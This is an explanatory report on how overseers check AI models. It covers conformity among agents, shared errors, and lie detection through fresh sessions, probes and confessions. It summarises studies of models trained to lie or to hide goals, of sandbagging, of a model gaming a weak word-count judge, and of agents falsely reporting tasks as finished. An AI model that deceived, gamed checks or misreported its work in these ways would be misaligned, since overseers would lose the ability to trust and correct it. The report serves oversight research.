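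These models had at most 70 billion weights, and the researchers had switched off private reasoning where a model offered it. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in a missing word in a sentence 100 times, then chose between words with and without seeing other participants' choices. When ten participants chose a word the model itself sometimes used, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often on average. When the participants chose a word with a very different meaning, they did not influence the model. Several words can fit such a sentence, so following the group was not necessarily a mistake. The result suggests strong models are most open to influence on matters of judgement, such as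 whether a new timetable explains a rise in bus journeys.

The peers' identity also matters. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open models adopted their peers' unanimous wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers had no group label. When the researchers told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", the rate was 16.4 per cent with blue peers and 4.2 per cent with green ones, although the colours meant nothing. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate for unlabelled peers and removed most of the effect of group labels.

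### Resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones

A model that follows its peers when they are wrong will also follow them when they are right. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared the harm and benefit of this conformity in four small models, each facing six simulated peers. When the peers were split, models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their right answers and corrected 32.7 per cent of their wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9 per cent of their right answers. When all six were right, models corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong ones. Compared with a split group, unanimous peers therefore raised the share of right answers abandoned by 47 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers corrected by only 19.

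This comparison exaggerates the difference because the right answer already led in the split group, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. A unanimous right group adds three votes for the right answer, whereas a unanimous wrong group removes its three votes and puts all six behind one wrong answer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5 per cent of its right answers when they were wrong and correcting 98.2 per cent of its wrong answers when they were right. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models accepted right answers from a unanimous group more often than they gave up right answers when the group was unanimously wrong. Together, the two studies show that models often follow a group without being able to tell whether it is right, but not that they are generally easier to mislead than to correct.

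Letting models see each other's answers can also hide mistakes from the overseer. When Qu and colleagues showed a model six peers that all gave the same wrong answer, the model changed 56.8 per cent of its own wrong answers to match theirs. An overseer can tell that something is wrong when models give different wrong answers, but may miss the error if the models see each other's answers and all agree on one mistake.

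Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that tell models to stand firm. They measured resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are unanimously wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are unanimously right. Every prompt that significantly raised resistance also lowered receptivity, including one that the researchers had written to avoid this trade-off. A prompt can make a model favour its own answer, but it doesn't provide evidence about which answer is right.

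On the broad questions, the strongest prompt raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. It therefore improves accuracy only if cases where a correct model has wrong peers are at least about twice as common as cases where a wrong model has correct peers. In a group of competent checkers, the second kind of case may well be more common.

Reasoning through the question first partly avoided the trade-off seen with the prompts. In 20 subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance from 71 to 78 per cent and receptivity from 63 to 73 per cent. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater who knew nothing of the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way. On the hard science questions, reasoning led to the same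 trade-off as the prompts, probably because the models rarely completed a correct derivation.

Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made their models less likely both to be misled and to accept correction. The reasoning behind each model's first answer was still in its context, which may have made it more likely to keep that answer even when it was wrong.

Studies disagree on whether discussion is worse than a vote on separate answers. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on whether members voice their disagreement.

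### False memories in a new session

A group's influence on a model can last after the conversation ends, which Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, call the Mandela effect, after the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. They tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then took part in a conversation where other agents argued for a false answer. The agents had no particular roles in some versions and played roles such as an expert or a doubter who comes to agree in others.

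To separate momentary agreement from lasting false memory, the researchers asked the question again at one of two points. For the short-term test, they asked it in the same conversation. For the long-term test, they asked it in a new session, after giving the model a summary of the conversation's conclusions. They counted the questions that a model had answered correctly alone but now got wrong.

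When the agents had no particular roles, GPT-5 lost 27 per cent of its right answers in the conversation but 3 per cent in the new session. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 53 per cent in the conversation and 49 per cent in the new session. Llama 3.1 8B lost more in the new session, 85 per cent compared with 62, perhaps because its summary presented the other agents' arguments as settled.

The paper highlights a larger recovery for GPT-5 with role-playing agents, from losing 31 per cent of its right answers to losing under 2 per cent. The lower figure conflicts with the paper's own error rates. GPT-5 got 17.6 per cent of the questions wrong when alone, so losing 2 per cent of its right answers could raise its error rate to about 19 per cent at most, but the paper reports 39 per cent. The results for several other models in this condition have the same discrepancy.

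The researchers' "long-term memory" is text in the model's context, so deleting the summary would remove the false memory. A chat program's memory feature or a coding agent's notes could also carry a group's conclusion into a new session.

Xu and colleagues tested three remedies, including two prompts. "Cognitive anchoring" tells the model to start from its own knowledge and justify any departure from it, while "source scrutiny" tells it to check the conversation for signs of manipulation. In the short-term test without roles, cognitive anchoring cut GPT-4o's losses from 46 per cent to 18 per cent, and source scrutiny cut them to 27 per cent. Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that such prompts may also make a model reject correct answers from its peers.

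The third remedy was further training. Llama 3.1 8B's losses to role-playing agents fell from 99.5 to 18.2 per cent after it was trained only on examples of resisting false stories. But when the other agents gave the correct answer, the model now wrongly answered 38.5 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly alone, apparently because it had learned to reject whatever the group said. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced this error rate to 1.1 per cent, with losses to false stories at 21.5 per cent. This is a better balance than the prompts achieved in Hussain and Nielbo's tests, but the 1.1 per cent covers only questions the model had answered correctly alone, so it doesn't measure whether the model accepts correction when it is wrong.

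### Mistakes that models share without contact

Separate sessions of different models avoid all these effects, but they don't give independent answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

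If each model is right 70 per cent of the time and there are three wrong options, the 60 per cent figure corresponds to a *c* of about 0.17 in the earlier formula for agreement, where *c* is the chance that a second answer repeats the first. An agreed answer is then right with probability 0.88, compared with 0.94 for independent models. Some of the overlap probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which might mislead people too.

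When models share mistakes, a majority can outvote the one that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those. This was about two and a half times as many joint failures as would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise measurements can understate how often all the models in a panel fail together.

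A common way to describe this loss of independence is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always err on the same items, the effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, on items where people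 often disagree, so some of these errors may be reasonable alternative readings.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The errors of one of the study's strong models and a small open model had a correlation of 0.07.

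### Accuracy and difference

A low correlation doesn't by itself make a good pair of checkers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two models have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their errors have correlation *r*, the probability that both are wrong is:

e₁ × e₂ + r × √(e₁ × (1 − e₁) × e₂ × (1 − e₂))

The table applies this formula to approximate figures from Hossain and colleagues. Their task had only two possible answers, so two models that were both wrong always gave the same answer.

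| Pair | Accuracy | Correlation | Both wrong | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 92% and 92% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| One strong, one weak | 92% and 66% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 35% |
| Two weak models | 66% and 66% | 0.20 | 16% | 36% |

Two strong models miss far fewer errors together than two weak ones, although their errors are more alike. Replacing one strong model with a weak one makes the errors more independent and reduces the joint errors slightly further, but the overseer then has to investigate more than five times as many disagreements, most of them caused by the weak model's mistakes.

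Choosing models from different families brings a similarly small gain. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so an overseer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

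### Adding a reviewer from another company

Song also had models from other companies look for the 150 errors planted in Claude Opus 4.6's work. One fresh review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7 per cent), compared with 64 (42.7 per cent) for two fresh reviews by Claude. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006 after correction for multiple tests).

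GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That gain of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (95 per cent confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more able one.

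Some evidence suggests that using different models helped. Two reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62 per cent of the errors that either had found, while reviews by Claude and an outside model shared 37 to 46 per cent. The outside models did better on the technical tutorials, and Claude did better on program code. But even Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to miss some of the same errors. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If their chances of finding an error had been unrelated, the two reviews together should have found about 96 errors, but they found 85.

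The size of the gain is also uncertain. The main comparison used the first run of each review, and Claude's first run was its best of three by a wide margin. Mixed pairs still found more errors across all the runs, catching 45 to 57 per cent of them, while pairs of Claude reviews caught 30 to 43 per cent.

A different model also makes mistakes of its own. Song attributed about 9 per cent of the outside reviewers' false alarms to their training. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool mentioned in the work didn't exist, perhaps because the reviewer's training hadn't covered it. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work in the original conversation.

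### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

Overseers usually measure shared errors on questions with known answers, but they can detect some without knowing the answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, and the overseer can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is false.

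Models tend to say yes, which makes such contradictions more common. After the researchers adjusted for this, the method caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the set of questions. In the other cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one. The method would probably miss an out-of-date population figure for this reason. If two models had both learned that a city has 280,000 people when it now has 320,000, both would agree that the population is below 300,000 and deny that it is above 300,000, so the overseer would find no contradiction.

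## Whether isolation exposes deception by AI models

Two models that share a mistake still report what they believe, whereas a lying model gives an answer it believes to be false. Whether a fresh copy of the lying model repeats the lie depends on where the motive is, with "motive" meaning only whatever makes the model lie. The motive can be in the prompt, in a lie the model has already told, or in the weights.

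Suppose the model in the bus example works out the correct rise of 24 per cent but reports 34. The official doesn't know this, so they give the spreadsheet to a fresh copy of the model and compare the two answers.

### A motive in the prompt

Perhaps the bus operator wrote the model's instructions and stated in them that the timetable contract depends on a rise of more than 30 per cent. A fresh copy that receives only the spreadsheet has nothing prompting it to inflate the figure and will probably answer 24. The official notices the contradiction and goes back to the data. But if the software adds the operator's instructions to every session, the fresh copy may answer 34 as well.

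Researchers use the same comparison to measure how often models lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 prompts that give a model a reason to misstate a fact, such as the US poverty rate. They also asked about each fact in three neutral prompts, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers were consistent, the researchers treated them as the model's belief and counted a contrary statement under pressure as a lie. If the neutral answers varied, they recorded the model as having no belief and did not count a lie.

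This comparison catches only false statements, and "a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false", according to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. For example, a report could give the correct figure of 24 per cent but leave out that a strike had kept passengers away the year before.

### An earlier lie that the model keeps up

Now suppose the operator's instructions have dropped out of the conversation, but the report with the 34 is still there. The official asks whether the figure is right, and the model defends it to stay consistent with its earlier answer. A fresh copy has no earlier answer to defend, so it will probably say 24. The official would then learn that the figure was wrong, but not that the model had lied.

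To keep up the lie, the model also has to make its other answers fit. A 34 per cent rise from 50,000 journeys gives 67,000. If the official asks for the latest monthly total and the model says 62,000, the official can see the contradiction without starting a fresh session.

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, measured how well models keep up a deception. They told models to deceive the user consistently throughout a conversation about trivia, translation or arithmetic. After the model gave a false answer, they gave it an unrelated task, then returned to the subject. For translation and arithmetic, the new question built on the false answer, so the model had to work out what followed from it.

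OpenAI's o1 gave a second false answer 91 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of those answers were consistent with the first, so it kept up a coherent lie in about 69 per cent of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B gave a second false answer only 7 to 8 per cent of the time, and only about half of those were consistent with the first. Up to 88 per cent of GPT-4o's second false answers were consistent with the first.

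The instruction to deceive stayed in the conversation, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of an earlier lie from the effect of the instruction. Gemini and Llama may have lost track of the instruction during the unrelated task. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the weaker results reflect limited multi-step reasoning. If so, today's much more capable models probably contradict themselves less, and an overseer has more to gain from checking their claims with a fresh copy.

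### A motive in the weights

In the last version of the example, nothing in the conversation encourages the model to lie, but training has given it a habit of overstating the results of transport projects. A fresh copy has the same weights and therefore the same habit, so it may also report 34 without communicating with the first copy. The official can still expose the lie by checking the spreadsheet, but not by comparing the copies' answers to the same question.

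Answers to different questions may still conflict, because a habit of lying about something rarely covers every related question. The model that Cooney and colleagues trained to assume that its user is a woman denies doing so when asked, but uses feminine forms in a translation. They tested such models, including versions that assume the user is a man, on unfamiliar questions where gender mattered but was not the subject. The versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden assumption in 78 per cent of cases, counting private reasoning as well as visible answers. If one copy gets the direct question and another gets the translation, their answers can conflict even though their weights are identical. In the bus example, a habit of inflating percentages might not extend to adding up a column of journeys, but the official would have to guess which question the habit doesn't cover.

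Some habits also depend on who is asking. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. For users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. It told both groups that it had no such goal. With enterprise customers, a probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest ones. With free users, it flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this setting the model may, in some sense, believe that it has no hidden goal.

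If an overseer leaves out the customer's status, the fresh copy will deny having the goal, and even its internal activity will look honest. Comparing what the model recommends to each kind of customer would reveal more than comparing its denials. The probe was similarly weak on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, separating its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

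### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

One early method was to look for traces that a lie leaves in the rest of the conversation. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found that GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80 per cent of follow-up questions, and never admitted a lie when asked whether it had just told one. They therefore wrote 48 yes-or-no questions that weren't about the lie itself. Half were about lying in general ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), ten were about simple facts, and the rest had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no.

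The researchers asked each question directly after the suspected lie, then reset the conversation to that point before asking the next. They fed the 48 answers into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights each answer and converts the total into a probability of lying. They trained it on 1,280 lies and 1,280 truthful answers by GPT-3.5. It separated lies from truths almost perfectly on new topics, with an AUROC above 0.99. When the model played roles that gave it a reason to lie, such as a salesperson selling a phone with a short battery life, the AUROC was 0.76.

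This procedure asks each question in isolation from the others, but always after the lie. The classifier seems to detect whether the conversation has left the model likely to lie again. Its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the chance that the model's next answers would be lies. It could flag a model that had been prompted to lie but had not yet done so, and it could miss a lie if the user then told the model to be truthful from then on.

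This signal disappears in an isolated context, because a fresh copy that has seen neither the lie nor the prompt behind it will answer the 48 questions the same way whether or not the first session lied. Pasting in the false statement alone probably wouldn't restore the signal. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying.

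Later tests have been much less favourable. Cooney and colleagues trained a new version of the classifier for each model they studied, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. The median was 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but 0.50, no better than chance, when training had given the model something to hide. The difference between prompting and training can't fully explain this gap, because the classifier also did poorly when the researchers used prompts instead of training to produce the same hidden beliefs about gender. Perhaps a model that conceals one specific thing doesn't change how it answers unrelated questions.

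### The 2026 lie-detection competition

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). EleutherAI, a research group that finished second on both public leaderboards, published the scores of several methods on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The table shows the average AUROC across three model families for each method that did not read the models' internal activity.

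| Method | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| The model's evaluation of itself | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A separate judge model | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| EleutherAI's final method | 0.97 | 0.88 |

EleutherAI's method used isolation with a different model, a small judge that first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. The judge then broke the reply into separate claims and, in a further step, judged whether the reply was deceptive. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised the average over both sets only from 0.93 to 0.95.

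The method worked well partly because many of the lies were factual claims the judge could check, such as the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta. EleutherAI asks how far this counts as lie detection. A judge that can answer a question correctly can identify a false statement without determining whether the other model believed it.

In one test, though, a judge could partly infer what the other model knew. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it had got wrong every time. Every question was paired with the same reply, that the model did not know the answer. This was false for the first 60 and true for the others. A smaller Qwen model's success or failure on each question predicted which replies were false, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

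The prediction worked because the two models' knowledge tends to overlap. This overlap makes agreement between models weaker evidence, but it helps a judge estimate another model's knowledge. It would not help the judge determine a fact specific to one session, such as whether the model in the bus example had worked out 24 before it wrote 34.

A fresh copy of the model can also read the transcript of the first session. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3.5 27B was good at judging its own conversations when they appeared to be another model's, but the approach did not work with Gemma or Nemotron models. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of research at Anthropic, reports that models trained to lie could identify their own lies when asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. So some models will expose a lie in a separate session even when the motive for it is in their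 weights and they would tell it again.

### Asking for a confession in the same conversation

The opposite approach is to ask the model about its conduct in the same conversation. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, December 2025) presents a way to train models for this. After the model answers, a further message asks it to report what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any uncertainties or conflicts.

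In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the original session has access to information that no fresh session can have. When the model writes its confession there, it can draw on everything that led to its answer, including internal activity it never put into words. If it calculated 24 per cent but wrote 34, some record of that exists only in the original session.

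The training is meant to make honesty the easier choice. The model earns a separate reward for an honest confession, and keeps whatever it earned for the original answer even if it admits to cheating. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of passing the tests by cheating, it will earn more by cheating. If the judge would then accept a false confession half the time, an honest confession will earn more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is plausible because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than search a whole answer for faults.

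In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting words. A typical task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right, and the judge missed more of these failures as training went on. The same judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. In one confession, the model noted that its first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

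The researchers also compared confessions before and after training on several tests unlike the training tasks. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved. When it had, training generally made it more likely to say so and to count it as a failure, except in a test that gave the model a reason to underperform, because a score above 50 per cent would stop its deployment. Many of the apparent failures to confess in that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not doing so to stay under the limit. The official would learn from such a confession that 34 was wrong, but not that the model had lied.

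Barak and colleagues also report that failures to confess were more common when models had been confused than when they had broken a rule on purpose. Confessions and fresh sessions may therefore catch different faults. A model that miscalculates the rise as 34 per cent without detecting the error cannot confess it, but a fresh copy may do the sum correctly.

There is some evidence that models can report on themselves without such training. After GPT-4o had answered the prompts in the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers matched the researchers' labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. After each denial, they asked whether the model had responded truthfully and measured how likely it was to admit a lie rather than deny one. This measure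 separated false denials from honest ones with a median AUROC of 0.91, about the same as their probe. The figure may be somewhat inflated, because they kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's private reasoning. In the July competition, by contrast, the baseline that relied on models evaluating themselves did no better than chance.

The main objection to confessions is self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to judge its own work leniently. A confession asks a model to judge work from its own earlier turn, and Khullar and colleagues name confessions as an example of such monitoring. But they measured the bias in models that had not been trained to confess, and rewarding honest confessions might reduce it. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own transcripts than about another model's. A model should do better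 on its own transcripts if access to its internal activity influences it more than leniency does, and worse if leniency is stronger.

Barak and colleagues accept that a model might answer an overseer's questions honestly in a confession but leave out a problem that the overseer didn't think to ask about. Reading the model's private reasoning might reveal such a problem, and in many of their comparisons a monitor did better when it read the reasoning than when it read the confession.

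### Why a contradiction does not prove a lie

Suppose the official has an answer of 34 per cent from the first session and repeated answers of 24 per cent from fresh sessions. The first session's instructions may have included a note that faulty ticket machines had missed 5,000 journeys in the latest month. Adding those journeys brings the total to 67,000 and the answer to 34 per cent. Both answers would then be honest, because the fresh sessions did not include the note.

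Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can change what a model believes even without new evidence of this kind. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and found it very difficult to make Gemini abandon the claim under questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they doubt that it was merely following instructions. Gemini gives its real name in a neutral session, and a researcher who assumed that it held the same belief in both sessions would label the answer "Qwen" a lie, although Gemini may have believed it.

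Further questions usually help establish what a model believes, but they are least reliable when the model is keeping up a lie, because it may answer them falsely too. The researcher then has to infer the belief from other contexts, where the model may believe something different. Isolation doesn't solve this problem, because a fresh session is another context.

A model may also make a false statement because it is writing fiction. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent, and the president asks it about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and expressionless face before assuring the president that the documents were safe. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may have treated the scene as fiction, in which case it was not trying to deceive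 anyone. Ren and colleagues had excluded obviously fictional prompts from MASK, but a capable model can apparently recognise less obvious ones.

Training can also produce a false answer as a reflex, which Smith and colleagues compare to an opossum playing dead. They give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. Its answers to Alice will contradict its answers to everyone else, but it may be responding only to the name, without trying to make Alice believe something.

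To tell such cases apart, they recommend making small changes to a prompt and observing how the model's behaviour changes. The official could delete only the sentence about the contract and leave everything else, including any note about ticket machines. Even if this repeatedly lowered the answer from 34 to 24, the model might have misread the data because of that sentence and never reached the right figure.

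## What a checker of working agents still needs to know

An official can throw away a report that contains a wrong percentage, but a mistake is harder to undo when the model works as an agent, using tools that can change files and databases. Suppose the model in the bus example also entered 67,000 monthly journeys in the operator's database when the true figure was 62,000. Deleting the mistake from the conversation or opening a new session leaves the 67,000 in the database, where the model may later read it and take it for evidence.

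Claude Code lets users rewind both the conversation and the code to an earlier point, but Anthropic warns that this undoes only changes made with the program's own file-editing tools. Changes made by other commands or outside programs remain, so the rewound session may contain no trace of something the agent did, and users can easily overlook this.

### Editing the record of a mistake

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's record no longer matches the world. The record is everything the agent can see: the task, its past actions, the messages its tools returned, and its reasoning. The researchers stopped agents partway through a task, saved the exact state of the environment, edited the record, and let another model take over.

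Their first experiment used planning tasks in which an agent fills a grid, such as a week of meals, by searching for the right item for each slot. They took 319 cases in which an agent had entered a wrong item. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued every case from four versions of the record, with at most 24 further steps. Recovery is the share of the next two or three unfinished slots that held the right item at the end. In most cases, these slots included the one with the wrong item.

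| Record given to the model that took over | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note naming the error and the right item | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right item | 44% |

The grid still contained the wrong item in all four versions. Both the truthful note and the rewritten record showed the right item, so a model that copied what it saw should have done better with the rewritten record than with the unedited one. The actual model did 6 percentage points worse with the rewritten record. Perhaps it treats the record as a list of what remains to be done and doesn't return to a slot that looks finished. That can't fully explain the loss, because nearly two-thirds of it came from other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why.

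The note helped mainly with the slot it named, which accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points gained over the empty note. In a follow-up on the same cases, a note that gave only the right item raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited record, but a note that only pointed out the error had no clear effect. Telling an agent only that an entry is wrong may therefore not help it much.

Besides being truthful, the note differed from the rewritten record in that it came at the end, in a user's message, and left the error visible, while the rewritten action was further back, in the agent's own turn, and hid the error. Tsui's experiments found that many models correct a mistake more readily in a user's message than in their own reply, which could favour the note. Testing a false note and a truthful correction in the agent's own turn would help to separate the effects of these differences, but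 the researchers tested neither. The step limit also cut off 71 per cent of the runs, although the gap between the two edits was already there after six steps.

### A success message for a change that never happened

The second experiment changed the application data as well as the record, using AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications that share a database. The researchers stopped an agent just after its first successful change to the data, such as sending an email. They then either kept the success message or replaced it with an error message, and either kept the change or undid it. The same two models continued from all four combinations in 65 tasks, for 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

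| Message in the record | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did about equally well whenever the message was true, and worse when it was false. They could build on a change that hadn't been made after a false success message, and sometimes repeated a change after a false failure message. In the tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical row in 51 per cent of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4 per cent after a true success message. GPT-5.5 did so in 19 and 11 per cent of runs, respectively.

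The researchers tested six more models, for a total of eight. In six of the eight, the effect of the message depended on the world in the same direction, at their stricter statistical threshold. But the messages also differed in content. The error message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was just the application's usual confirmation. A similar test on the planning tasks found a difference of about 4 percentage points, compared with 27. Technical problems prevented the planned analysis program for AppWorld from running, so the results come from a replacement that the researchers checked against a second version.

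The false messages in AppWorld were artificial. In the original runs, all 72 changes reported as successful had happened. On the planning tasks, though, agents produced misleading records on their own. They said they were finished in 1,074 of 1,350 runs, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong item that the environment had correctly reported storing. A reviewer who read only the log would see a successful action.

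Neither experiment included an isolated reviewer, but both bear on what an overseer should do after a reviewer finds a fault. The overseer should correct the actual state of the work and keep an honest record of the mistake for whichever session continues it. Anthropic advises users who have corrected Claude more than twice on one issue to clear the conversation and start again with a better prompt. This removes the failed attempts from the context, along with the snowballing and self-conditioning they can cause, but the new prompt should mention anything those attempts left behind.

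### What to withhold from the checker

The arguments for isolation mostly support withholding the first session's reasoning. A fresh session can also lack the task, the evidence or access to the current state of the world, and each gap hides a different fault. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, provides several examples. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a generator that writes a proof, a verifier that checks the proof separately from the reasoning behind it, and a reviser.

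A checker needs to know the intended task. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Of the answers that passed its verifier, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those solved a problem Erdős had not meant, usually because Aletheia did not have the database's definitions and read a technical term in another accepted sense. A verifier without those definitions has no grounds to reject such a proof, because it is valid for the question as worded.

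One of Aletheia's answers relied on a "classical result" from a 1976 paper by Galambos. The paper exists, but the result isn't in it. A verifier that can't open the paper sees only a plausible reference. Code reviewers have the same problem when they see a change but not the program around it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison at OpenAI in which people judged GPT-5's code reviews. GPT-5 found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run the code than when it saw only the change.

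A checker needs to know the state of the world the agent acted on. In AppWorld, a reviewer who read only the transcript would believe a false success message, but querying the database would show that the change was missing. For the same reason, an evaluator built at Anthropic clicks through a running application as a user would. In a music program written by another agent, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound.

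A checker needs to see an agent's reasoning, because withholding it can hide copying or a lie. Three of Aletheia's correct solutions had earlier counterparts in the mathematical literature. A copied proof and a rediscovered one can look the same, so the team searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs of copying. They found no direct copying, but could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solutions in training.

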